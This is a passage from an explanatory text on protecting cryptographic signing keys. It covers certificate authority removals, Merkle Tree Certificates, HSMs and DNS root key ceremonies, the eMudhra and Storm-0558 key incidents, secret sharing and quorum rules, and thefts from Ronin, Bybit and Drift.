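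The shorter schedule also leaves less time to fix mistakes. Ristić (2026) calculates in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that a site which renews a 47-day certificate after 30 days has about two weeks to repair a failed renewal. A site that renews a seven-day certificate on the fourth day has three days, or perhaps only one over a weekend.

### Removing a certificate authority

A root programme can remove a CA altogether, which usually ends the CA's business in website certificates. After the Comodo breach, ENISA suggested that some CAs might be too large to fail. At that time, browser makers had never removed one of the largest. In 2017 Google proposed withdrawing Chrome's trust from Symantec, one of the largest CAs, after a dispute over certificates issued without proper checks. Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates from spring 2018 and the rest from that October, about a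 year and a half after the proposal. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA. Google had shown that it could remove a very large CA, but it had to do so slowly enough for websites to switch to another.

More recent removals have spared existing certificates. Chrome and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust after November 2024 over its failures to follow the rules. Cloudflare reports that Entrust arranged for another CA, SSL.com, to supply its customers. In 2025 Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary, for certificates first logged after 31 July. Google had lost confidence in how all three companies followed rules and corrected mistakes, but it did not allege a break-in like DigiNotar's at any of them.

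A cut-off date works only if CAs cannot evade it by backdating certificates. The CA/Browser Forum (2019) recorded that CAs had done this several times to avoid new requirements. Chrome now uses the earliest log timestamp instead of the date on the certificate, as the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains. A CA can write any date on a certificate, but it would need the log operators' help to backdate a log timestamp.

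### Merkle Tree Certificates

The next design combines issuing a certificate with logging it. Browser makers want it mainly because signatures that resist quantum computers are large. One standard type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type today, and each certificate needs signatures from the CA and at least two logs.

With a Merkle Tree Certificate (MTC), the CA puts many certificates into one public tree and signs only the root hash. The website sends the browser an inclusion proof, like the numbers 31 and 51 in the example above. If the browser has already received the root hash in the background, the connection needs no further signature from the CA or the logs. Until then, the website can use a larger certificate that includes the signatures. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is the draft standard, with contributors from Google, Apple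 and Cloudflare.

Google and Cloudflare have tried the system on real traffic. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial with 1,000 domains and half of the installations of a test version of Chrome. The longest proof took 512 bytes, and Valenta expects 700 to 800 bytes if the whole web adopts the system. Every certificate in the trial had a conventional one as a fallback.

In late 2026 MTCs were close to public use. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, Google expects CAs to offer them very early in 2027 and reports that most other major browsers have announced support. Under the plan in Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), established log operators will go first and other CAs will follow from the third quarter of 2027. Cloudflare is building a CA to issue MTCs, and Let's Encrypt (2026) has a contract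 worth more than €1 million to develop its own. According to Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026), Apple will require three cosignatures and limit the certificates to seven days.

Software that accepts only MTCs will reject any certificate that is missing from a public tree. But an intruder who controls a CA could still add a false entry to its tree, and someone would have to notice it. Google is exploring a way for CAs to publish their evidence of domain control so that anyone can verify it. Outsiders could then spot an entry added without a valid check, even if the domain's owner was not watching.

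### What a DigiNotar-style intruder could still do

An intruder who controlled a trusted CA's signing software today could still skip the token check and sign a certificate for any name. To deceive the users of a major browser, the intruder would also have to log the certificate. Google would probably find a false certificate for its own domains within a day or so after it was logged, and browser makers could then block it within hours, whereas DigiNotar's false Google certificate worked for 50 days. A day or two is still long enough to collect passwords, which keep working after browsers block the certificate.

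A false certificate for a domain that nobody monitors could work in browsers until it expired. The maximum lifetime is now 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. For an MTC, Apple's rule sets it at seven days. An intruder who still had access to the CA's systems could sign a replacement each time one expired. Once someone discovered the break-in, investigators would depend less on the CA's own records than Fox-IT did, because the logs would list every certificate that browsers could have accepted.

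The intruder would have more time against software that does not require logging, because monitors would have no public record to find. Such software may also accept a certificate that lasts longer than the Forum allows, and it often receives no block list from a browser maker. The false certificate could then work for years, until the CA's own certificate expired or someone noticed the attack by other means.

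## Hardware security modules and key ceremonies

Certificate Transparency lets outsiders see which certificates a CA has signed, but it does not protect the CA's signing key. CAs, banks and cloud companies usually keep such keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). They create and use the most important keys at key ceremonies, scripted procedures that staff carry out in front of witnesses.

### How an HSM works

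A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer in a sealed case, with its own processor, memory and source of random numbers. When a server sends a command to create a key pair, the HSM generates the private key from its own random numbers, stores it, and returns only the public key. The owner gives the private key a label. To get a signature, the server sends the data and the label, and the HSM returns the signature. If the owner has marked the key as non-exportable, no command will make the HSM release it, so an intruder who takes over the server cannot copy the key.

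HSMs also break, and a key stored in only one device would be lost with it. Most HSMs can therefore wrap a key, or encrypt it under a second key called the wrapping key, before releasing it. The wrapped copy is useless on its own, so the owner can store it on a smartcard or send it by courier. Another HSM that holds the wrapping key can unwrap it. Anyone who has both the wrapped copy and the wrapping key can recover the private key, so the owner has to guard the wrapping key just as closely.

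Operators identify themselves to the HSM with passwords, PINs or smartcards. The owner can give each account different powers, so that the server's account can request signatures but cannot back up or delete keys. The owner can also require several people's cards for one action. If someone steals the device and tries to open it, the HSM erases its keys when sensors in the case detect the intrusion.

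The US government standard for these devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible signs on the case. At Level 3, the device must erase its secrets when someone opens a cover, and it must identify each operator individually. At Level 4, the tamper detection must surround the whole device. Independent laboratories test the devices.

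Certified devices can still have serious flaws. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described one in security chips made by the German company Infineon, some of which had been certified under the previous version of the standard. To save time, the chips' software chose the prime numbers for RSA keys from a far smaller set than it should have. An attacker could therefore work out a 2,048-bit private key from the public key alone, even though the private key had never left the chip. This would take at most about 140 years of processor time, which could be split among many rented computers. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

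The other flaw, described in Bond and Anderson's *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (2001), was in the wrapping commands of a module that banks used for cash machines. A bank set up a new key for a machine in two parts, so that no employee knew all of it. The module combined the parts with XOR, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. But it also accepted the same part twice, and because every bit then matched, the resulting key was all zeros. A dishonest programmer could then tell the module to wrap the bank's PIN key under the all-zero key and could decrypt the result on any computer.

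### The HSM signs what it receives

Even an HSM that works correctly signs whatever an authorised caller submits. It can check the caller's password and permissions, but it can't distinguish a customer's certificate request from an intruder's. The intruder at DigiNotar relied on this, using keys that staff had left active.

An owner can reduce the risk by letting fewer programs call the HSM. The strictest version is to keep the HSM off every network and switch it on only when several people are in the room. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* points out that a disconnected HSM cannot produce new signatures by itself, so people have to meet regularly to make them. This is practical only for a key that is rarely used to sign, such as the one at the top of the DNS.

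### A ceremony for the DNS root key

Some domains sign their DNS records, and the signatures form a chain, like the certificates for websites. The root key authenticates the .org key, which authenticates the keys of domains under .org. Software that checks these signatures stores the public half of the root key. Someone who had the private half and could divert traffic could forge a signed answer for any domain name.

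IANA, the part of the non-profit ICANN that maintains the internet's central registries, looks after the root key. This key is used only to sign the keys that the US company Verisign uses to sign the root's records each day. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists these signings, usually four a year, each covering three months. IANA keeps HSMs and everything needed to activate them at each of its two sites, on the east and west coasts of the United States.

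An administrator runs the ceremony from a script. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* assigns an internal witness to check each step and record any departure from the script. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, the administrator may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without that witness. A second administrator and witness stay in the ceremony room while the first pair are at the safes.

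Two employees each open a different safe, one containing the HSMs and the other containing safe deposit boxes with the smartcards that activate the HSMs. Each box needs two keys, one held by the administrator and one by a "crypto officer", an outside volunteer. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires crypto officers to have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. Any three of the seven cards for an HSM will activate it, and IANA tries to have at least four officers present in case one can't take part.

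The officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time. Under IANA's published policy, every card has the PIN 11223344. Security therefore comes from the locked boxes and the people in the room, and an officer who forgets the PIN cannot stop the signing of the DNS root.

IANA must next confirm that the keys it is about to sign are Verisign's. It can trace them to the previous set, or a recognised representative of Verisign can vouch for them. The HSM then signs the keys. Each signature may be valid for at most 21 days and must normally expire within 180 days, so a set of false signatures would stop working within about six months. The officers must stay until staff deactivate the HSM.

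Anyone can watch the ceremony online, and members of the public can apply to attend. An outside auditor also attends, and IANA publishes records of the ceremony. For the ceremony of 30 April 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (IANA, 2026) provides the script with notes made on the day, footage from three cameras, the logs of the HSM and the signing computer, and a copy of the computer's operating system. There are three signing logs, one for going ahead with a planned change of root key and two for backing out. Staff also destroyed two old HSMs and published certificates of destruction for their critical parts. IANA (2026) reported that the root key operation had passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

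For backup, IANA encrypts copies of the root key and stores them in sealed, numbered bags. It has split the key that encrypts them among seven other outsiders, any five of whom can restore it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. If couriers lose track of a new root key's backup on the way to a site, IANA must treat the new key as compromised and may not put it into use.

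These arrangements make the key hard to misuse, but they also make legitimate use awkward. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA produced three quarters' worth of signatures at once, and it did the same in February 2021. Its rules allow this when there is reasonable doubt about whether the next ceremonies can go ahead, but the extra signatures then need guarding until the periods they cover begin.

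An attacker seeking a false signature would have to corrupt the administrator, the witness, both safe controllers and three officers, or slip a mistake into the script or the software and hope that none of them noticed. The second way is probably easier. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* argues that seven cardholders who rely on one faulty script don't provide seven independent technical judgments. Publishing the script and the logs lets outside experts examine them without time pressure, though in many cases only after the HSM has signed.

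### The key change of October 2026

ICANN changed the root key on schedule, at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. Four days later, it announced that the change was complete and that it was looking into reports of trouble on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

According to ICANN, it was only the second such change. The first was in October 2018, a year later than planned. A change is risky because software that does not have the new key will reject every signed answer, cutting off the people who depend on that software. IANA therefore generated the key in April 2024 and, according to its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, published it in the root on 11 January 2025, 21 months before using it. IANA is due to revoke the old key, which dates from 2016, on 11 January 2027 and delete it from the HSMs that April.

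The next change will be harder. The root has used RSA keys since 2010, and ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would replace RSA with an elliptic-curve method. ICANN would generate the new key in 2027 and finish retiring the old one in 2030.

### How eMudhra certified keys that anyone could guess

eMudhra, an Indian CA, held a ceremony on 30 April 2025 to create keys for new intermediate certificates. It meant to export the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers who had to keep their data there. Because the keys would travel, the company approved a change to its usual script. After creating each key, the script would wrap it, unwrap it and import it back into the HSM as a rehearsal.

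*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanations to Mozilla and Google. The original keys were sound, but after the rehearsal the HSM held two objects with the same label for each CA, and the participants did not realise that their data differed. They prepared the certificate requests from the re-imported objects, which a fault in the script had made extremely weak. eMudhra had not yet worked out exactly how this happened. It signed the requests with its own root key and also sent them to Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, for a second signature, so that software that trusted Sectigo's root would accept the new intermediates too.

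These keys used elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the private key is a number and the public key is the result of adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. If the number is random and dozens of digits long, nobody can feasibly work it out from the public key. Hochstein reports that the many jokes about the number four after the incident referred to one of eMudhra's private keys. Anyone could find a private key of 4 by calculating the public keys for the first few numbers and comparing each with the one in the certificate. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reports that recovering the keys took less than a second.

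eMudhra could have caught the mistake at the ceremony with a simple check, comparing the public key in each certificate request with the one the HSM produced when it created the original key. It could also have given the test copies different labels, or deleted them after the rehearsal. The usual check on a certificate request could not reveal the mistake, because it only confirms that the requester signed with the matching private key, and a weak key also produces a valid signature. Sectigo also signed, though it could have tested for very small private keys.

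The HSM prevented unauthorised export of the weak keys, but this did not help because an attacker could calculate them from public certificates. Hochstein traces the error to the complexity of the ceremony. It was more complicated because customers had asked, partly for security, for their data to stay in particular countries, and because a rehearsal was held as a precaution.

More than 17 months passed before anyone reported the problem. On 17 October 2026 an outside researcher named Wayne used all eight private keys to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" and sent the signatures to the root programmes. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website set up to explain the incident, records that Firefox and Chrome blocked the eight certificates the same day. Apple blocked them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

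The site also reports that the CT logs contained no certificates from the eight intermediates for the whole period. It concludes that nobody could have used the keys against Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari, which all require logging. Attacks on software that does not require logging would not necessarily appear in the logs, and nobody knows whether there were any. Much of that software also ignores revocation, so its users had to wait for updates. The site lists more than 20 affected packages, including Debian and Ubuntu, the programming language Go and several tools for Python.

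eMudhra then announced that it would leave the worldwide business in website certificates and move its customers to other CAs. Chrome and Mozilla removed one of its roots. Google spared the other at first, but in November the Chrome Root Program wrote that eMudhra had not answered questions about its handling of keys in a way that ruled out wider danger. Chrome would therefore reject certificates under that root if they were first logged after 16 November. Existing ones would continue to work. Some of the disruption fell on the public: Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the bug report for the case, links to complaints that two Indian government websites would no longer load.

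At the end of October, eMudhra appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an independent reviewer, according to Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). KPMG was still investigating at the start of November, so the account of what happened at the ceremony comes only from eMudhra.

### The Microsoft signing key that spies used in 2023

In eMudhra's case, the cause is fairly clear but the harm is unknown. By contrast, a hacking group used one of Microsoft's signing keys to read US officials' email in 2023. Investigators could identify the victims but never found out how the group had obtained the key. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that examined major computer intrusions.

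When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider's login system issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. Anyone with the signing key can therefore make a token for any user without the password or any contact with the login system. Microsoft gives the name Storm-0558 to the group that forged tokens this way and describes it as based in China. The US Cyber Safety Review Board links the group to the Chinese government.

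The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023 through an alert its staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which detected unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or infected devices, and realised only on 26 June that they were signing their own tokens.

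### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys manually and infrequently. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual process, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had automated key replacement for its business customers but not yet for consumers, and no system warned staff when a key was too old.

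Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a stolen consumer key opened government mailboxes that it should not have been able to open. In 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place. Its software library checked that a token's signature was valid, but not whether that type of key was allowed to sign tokens for that type of account. Developers of the mail system assumed that the library checked both, so from 2022 the system accepted business tokens signed with a consumer key. With the stolen key, an attacker could use this flaw to open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

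The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys manually, finished automating the process, or set up alerts for ageing keys. That is right about this key, but nobody knows how the group got it, so it is unclear whether the group could have taken a newer one in the same way.

### The theft that Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft and assigned teams to investigate them. One was that an insider had copied the key when it was created, and another was that an adversary had a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. Nine months later, the company had not established which hypothesis, if any, was true.

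Meanwhile, on 6 September 2023, Microsoft had written that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump. A software fault had left the key in the snapshot. Staff then moved the file to a debugging system on the ordinary company network, where Storm-0558, which had taken over an engineer's account, could have reached it. Microsoft said it had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable explanation.

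Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. In the correction, Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that an operational error had let the key out of the secure environment and that the group had found it through the engineer's account. Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its first version were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw could not judge their own risk.

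Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's network in 2021. Microsoft believes the group had infected the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, before Microsoft gave the engineer access to its network from that laptop. The group looked for documents about identity systems while it was there. This makes a link to the stolen key plausible, but Microsoft has produced no specific evidence of one.

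The Board recommended keeping signing keys in isolated systems such as HSMs, but accepted that conventional HSMs may not be able to handle the largest cloud services. A key that never left an HSM could not have ended up in a server's crash dump. The Board also wanted cloud companies to replace keys automatically, perhaps every month, and to keep logs of all access to a key for at least two years after the key expires.

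Google had adopted another defence after hackers broke into its systems in 2009. Where possible, it records each token it issues and rejects any token that is not in its database. A thief with a genuine signing key would also need to tamper with the database. This protects against a copied key, but not against an intruder who gets the login system to issue the token, since the system would record that token like any other.

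After Microsoft disabled the 2016 key, it saw Storm-0558 almost immediately start sending phishing messages to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

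## Splitting control of a key among several people

Storm-0558 needed only one stolen key. An owner can make such a theft harder with a quorum, or k-of-n rule. For example, activating IANA's HSMs requires three of seven smartcards. Other owners divide the key itself, or give each custodian a separate key and require a minimum number of signatures.

### Secret sharing

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the best-known way to divide a key. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the secret is the height of a straight line at x = 0, and each custodian gets the line's height at a different position. Any two custodians can recover the secret because two points determine a line, but one custodian can't because a line through a single point can have any slope.

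The arithmetic uses remainders, as in the key exchange between Alice and Bob. Suppose the secret is 7 and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 13. The dealer, who splits the secret, picks a slope at random, here 5, and calculates 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 12, 17 and 22, which leave remainders of 12 for Alice, 4 for Bob and 9 for Carol.

Bob and Carol can recover the secret together. Their points are one step apart, so the slope is 9 − 4 = 5. Going back two steps from Bob's point gives 4 − 10 = −6, and adding 13 gives 7. Alice and Bob can recover it more quickly by doubling her share and subtracting his, which gives 24 − 4 = 20, and then subtracting 13 to get 7.

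Bob can learn nothing about the secret from his share alone, however fast his computer is. His share of 4 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 2, a secret of 1 with a slope of 8, and so on through all 13 possible secrets. Each secret needs exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope. For a real key, the dealer replaces 13 with a prime number larger than any possible key. For a quorum of three, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree k − 1.

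Secret sharing protects a key in storage. To use the key, the custodians have to reassemble it on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy it and then use it without the quorum. The dealer, who splits the key into shares, also knows the whole key at the start.

### Threshold signatures

With a threshold signature, custodians sign using their shares and never assemble the key. Suppose signing meant multiplying the message by the key, again keeping the remainder after division by 13. A message of 3 and the key of 7 would give 21, which leaves 8. Alice multiplies the message by her share and gets 36, which leaves 10. Bob does the same with his share and gets 12. Combining these results as they combined their shares gives 2 × 10 − 12 = 8, the correct signature.

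In this toy version, anyone could divide the signature by the message to find the key. A real scheme called BLS prevents this by replacing the multiplication with elliptic-curve arithmetic, which eMudhra's keys also use. Nobody can feasibly reverse this arithmetic if the key is large and random. Some other types of signature require the custodians' devices to exchange several rounds of messages.

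The custodians can also create a key without a dealer. Each picks a random secret, splits it among the whole group, and adds up the shares received from everyone. These totals are shares of the key, the sum of all the secrets, which nobody ever calculates.

### Multi-signature wallets

Cryptocurrency owners often use a multi-signature wallet, in which each custodian has their own complete key. The wallet is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It releases money only with valid signatures from at least k of the n custodians.

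Erinle, Kethepalli and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of wallet designs, that a threshold scheme produces one ordinary signature and hides the custodians, while a multi-signature wallet shows each custodian's address on the blockchain. The visible addresses help an attacker choose whom to target, but they also help investigators see afterwards which keys signed.

### The chance of defeating a quorum

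Suppose an attacker tries every custodian, and each one yields with probability p, whether through theft, deception, bribery or threats. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least k of n yield is:

P = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For a 3-of-7 rule in which each person has a 5% chance of yielding (p = 0.05), C(7, 3) is 35, so the chance that exactly three yield is 35 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^4, or about 0.36%. The chance that at least three yield is about 0.4%. If any one of the seven could use the key alone, the attacker's chance of success would be about 30%.

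The protection disappears against an attacker who is much more likely to succeed with each person. At p = 0.5, the 3-of-7 rule fails about 77% of the time, so a single custodian, who fails 50% of the time, would be safer. The two are equally safe when p is about 0.26. Above that, the attacker gains more from having seven people to try than he loses from needing three of them. At p = 0.5, a 5-of-7 rule would fail only about 23% of the time, but the owner would need five people for every legitimate use.

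The formula also leaves out the chance that someone reports the approach, which could end the attack before it reaches a third custodian.

### Causes that custodians share

Independence is the formula's weakest assumption. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one event defeats all seven custodians. The total risk at p = 0.05 is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.004, or about 2.4%, six times the earlier figure. Moving to a 5-of-7 rule would lower it only to 2.0%, because a stricter quorum doesn't make the shared event less likely.

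Custodians who work for the same employer may depend on the same administrator, who can get into all their computers. Those in the same jurisdiction may receive the same court order, and those who meet in one place can be kidnapped together. Custodians may also use the same vendor's software or read transactions on the same website.

Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. Its validators, the computers that run the network, controlled its funds with a threshold key. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which summarises the company's report, says that the attacker registered a validator with the minimum deposit and never joined the active group, but could still connect to its members. The members shared a networking library from another supplier, and a flaw in it let the attacker run programs on their machines and copy their key shares without having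 to deceive the operators. The attacker could then sign withdrawals without the network's involvement.

### Four of Ronin's nine keys belonged to one company

Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its online game, Axie Infinity. Ronin's bridge held money that players had moved from another blockchain, Ethereum, and released it when five of nine validators signed. On 23 March 2022 a thief used five validators' keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) values the loss at $624 million.

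Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker got into the company's systems after an employee fell for a targeted phishing message. The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a separate body connected with the game. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to help with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so an intruder at Sky Mavis could get the DAO's signature too.

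If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of nine independent custodians, a 5-of-9 rule would fail about once in 30,000 attempts. But Sky Mavis held four of the keys, so the attacker needed to compromise only Sky Mavis and any one of the other five validators, which raises the chance to about 1.1%. The forgotten permission removed the need to compromise another validator, raising the chance to 5%.

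Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) described the attack as "socially engineered, rather than a technical flaw". The attackers did gain access through social engineering, but leaving the DAO's permission active was an administrative error. Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network, and a higher threshold might have delayed withdrawals. It discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

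After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight, replaced Sky Mavis's validators and planned to increase the total number to 21 and eventually more than 100. It blamed the theft on the small number of validators, but adding more helps only if different organisations run them.

Three months later a thief used two of the five signers' keys to take about $100 million from another bridge, Harmony. A 2-of-5 rule is weak even with independent custodians, and fails about 2.3% of the time at p = 0.05.

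### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, kept a large reserve of ether in a multi-signature wallet that needed approval from three of six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). On 21 February 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, says that half an hour later the chief financial officer phoned Zhou to say all the ether was gone. The thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had taken more than $1.4 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

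The executives approved transfers through a website run by Safe, the company that supplied the wallet. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports the findings of Safe and the security company Mandiant. On 4 February one of Safe's developers downloaded a program presented as a stock-investment simulator, probably after being tricked into it. The attackers used the infected laptop to take over the developer's open sessions with Safe's cloud provider, which let them bypass the second login check. They worked at times that matched the developer's schedule. From 19 February Safe's website contained their code.

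*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructed what the code did, and found that it left other customers alone. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code saved the genuine details and sent a different transaction to the signer's hardware wallet, a small device that stores a private key and signs with it. The code then restored the genuine details, so the next signer presumably also saw the expected transfer on the website. Each of the three executives unknowingly signed the attackers' transaction.

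That transaction replaced the program that enforced the three-signature rule with one that only the attackers controlled. The transaction itself moved no money, but the attackers emptied the Ethereum wallet within three minutes.

The hardware wallets had received the false transaction, so a signer could in principle have noticed it on the device's screen. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou signed last and said he had not checked the data there. Checking would have been difficult because, depending on the model, the screen showed either nothing readable or a list of addresses and codes. The most important difference from an ordinary ether transfer was an operation type of 1 instead of 0, but Bybit had approved a genuine type 1 transaction in January. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) points out that many users routinely approve such requests because wallets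 show technical data that reveals little about what a transaction will do.

Requiring all six signatures would have helped only if one of the extra signers had spotted that difference. All of them would have seen the same misleading website.

### Checking the transaction independently

Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. A simpler program that could only transfer money would have had no command for replacing itself, and hardware wallets could have displayed its transactions in plain terms. Safe has since made its server reject any proposed transaction whose signature does not match its details. This check would expose the switch described above, but attackers who control the website can still change what signers see.

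Signers can also prepare a transaction in one interface and approve it in another. Curvegrid suggests this and sells a product for the first step. An exchange could instead run its own copy of Safe's website. Either arrangement would force an attacker to compromise two systems, as long as the signers compare what the two show.

Automated checks could take over some of this work. Bybit already had a system that inspected suspicious withdrawals, but an engineer at the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that transactions can look normal to such systems when an attacker has gained access through deception. A check also has to come before the last signature, because Bybit's wallet would execute any transaction with three valid signatures, whoever submitted it. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that several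 independent signing systems each work out what the exact data will do and sign only if this matches what the customer authorised. European payment rules already apply a similar principle by requiring the code that approves a payment to be tied to its amount and recipient.

A delay would give people time to notice a mistake. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (Swambo, 2022) describes a wallet that holds each withdrawal for a set period, during which the owner or an automated server can cancel it. To protect Bybit, the delay would also have had to cover changes to the wallet's program.

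### Signatures collected in advance at Drift

On 1 April 2026 an attacker took about $280 million from Drift, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. Drift had a five-member Security Council, and any two members could use its administrative powers by signing a transaction. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, the attacker got two members to sign malicious transactions through phishing or misleading requests. The attacker kept the signed transactions and later used them to take over the council's powers. The attacker then introduced a worthless token as collateral, inflated its price, loosened withdrawal limits and borrowed Drift's valuable assets against the token.

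A Solana transaction normally expires within a couple of minutes. Drift said the attack involved durable nonces, which keep a signed transaction valid until someone uses it (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). An attacker can therefore deceive one signer now and another days later, without either seeing any effect in between. Making signatures expire quickly would force the attacker to get both signatures at nearly the same time.

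The two signers may not have knowingly approved anything. BlockSec worked from blockchain records before Drift had published a full account. A later update from Drift, reported by the news site ForkLog, listed three likely ways the attackers got in: an employee copied a code repository offered under a false pretext, another installed a fake wallet app, or a flaw let code run when someone opened a file. Malware on the signers' devices could then have produced the signatures. In the first two cases, the attackers would still have deceived staff, but into installing software rather than approving a misleading transaction.

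### When a custodian loses a key

A strict quorum makes theft harder but makes it easier to lose access altogether. This happened in 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society whose members study encryption. It held its leadership election on Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and counting the votes required all three parts, so that no two trustees could secretly read individual votes or decide the result.

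Voting closed on 16 November, but one trustee had lost their key. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could recover the result, in a statement reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025). The public election page showed that two trustees had submitted their parts and one had not, so outsiders could confirm why there was no result. According to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, the trustee resigned and the society reran the election from 21 November to 20 December. The society also wrote clearer procedures for trustees and changed the rule to 2-of-3.

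The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but the owner of an encrypted archive or a cryptocurrency wallet might lose access permanently. An all-of-n rule also gives each custodian a veto. A trustee who disliked the likely winner could have cancelled the election by destroying a key and claiming it was an accident, though nothing suggests this happened.

The same formula gives the risk of a lockout, which occurs when more than n − k custodians lose their keys. The table assumes independent custodians, each with a 5% chance of yielding to an attacker and a 5% chance of losing their key.

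| Rule | Attacker gets enough keys | Owner is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |

On these figures, the IACR's new rule makes a lockout about 20 times less likely but misuse almost 60 times more likely. Any two trustees can now decrypt the votes together, which the original rule prevented. Readers raised this objection in the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), and one proposed a 3-of-5 rule. Under that rule, two dishonest trustees could not decrypt anything, and the count could go ahead even if two trustees lost their keys. The IACR would have to find five people who can look after a key, and they would need to store their keys in different ways so that a faulty update to one model of device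 could not erase all five keys.

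## Insiders who steal or sell keys and access

A quorum protects a key in case one custodian yields, and some custodians yield for money. An insider is someone who misuses the access their job gives them. They may hand over the key itself, the right to use it, or information about customers.

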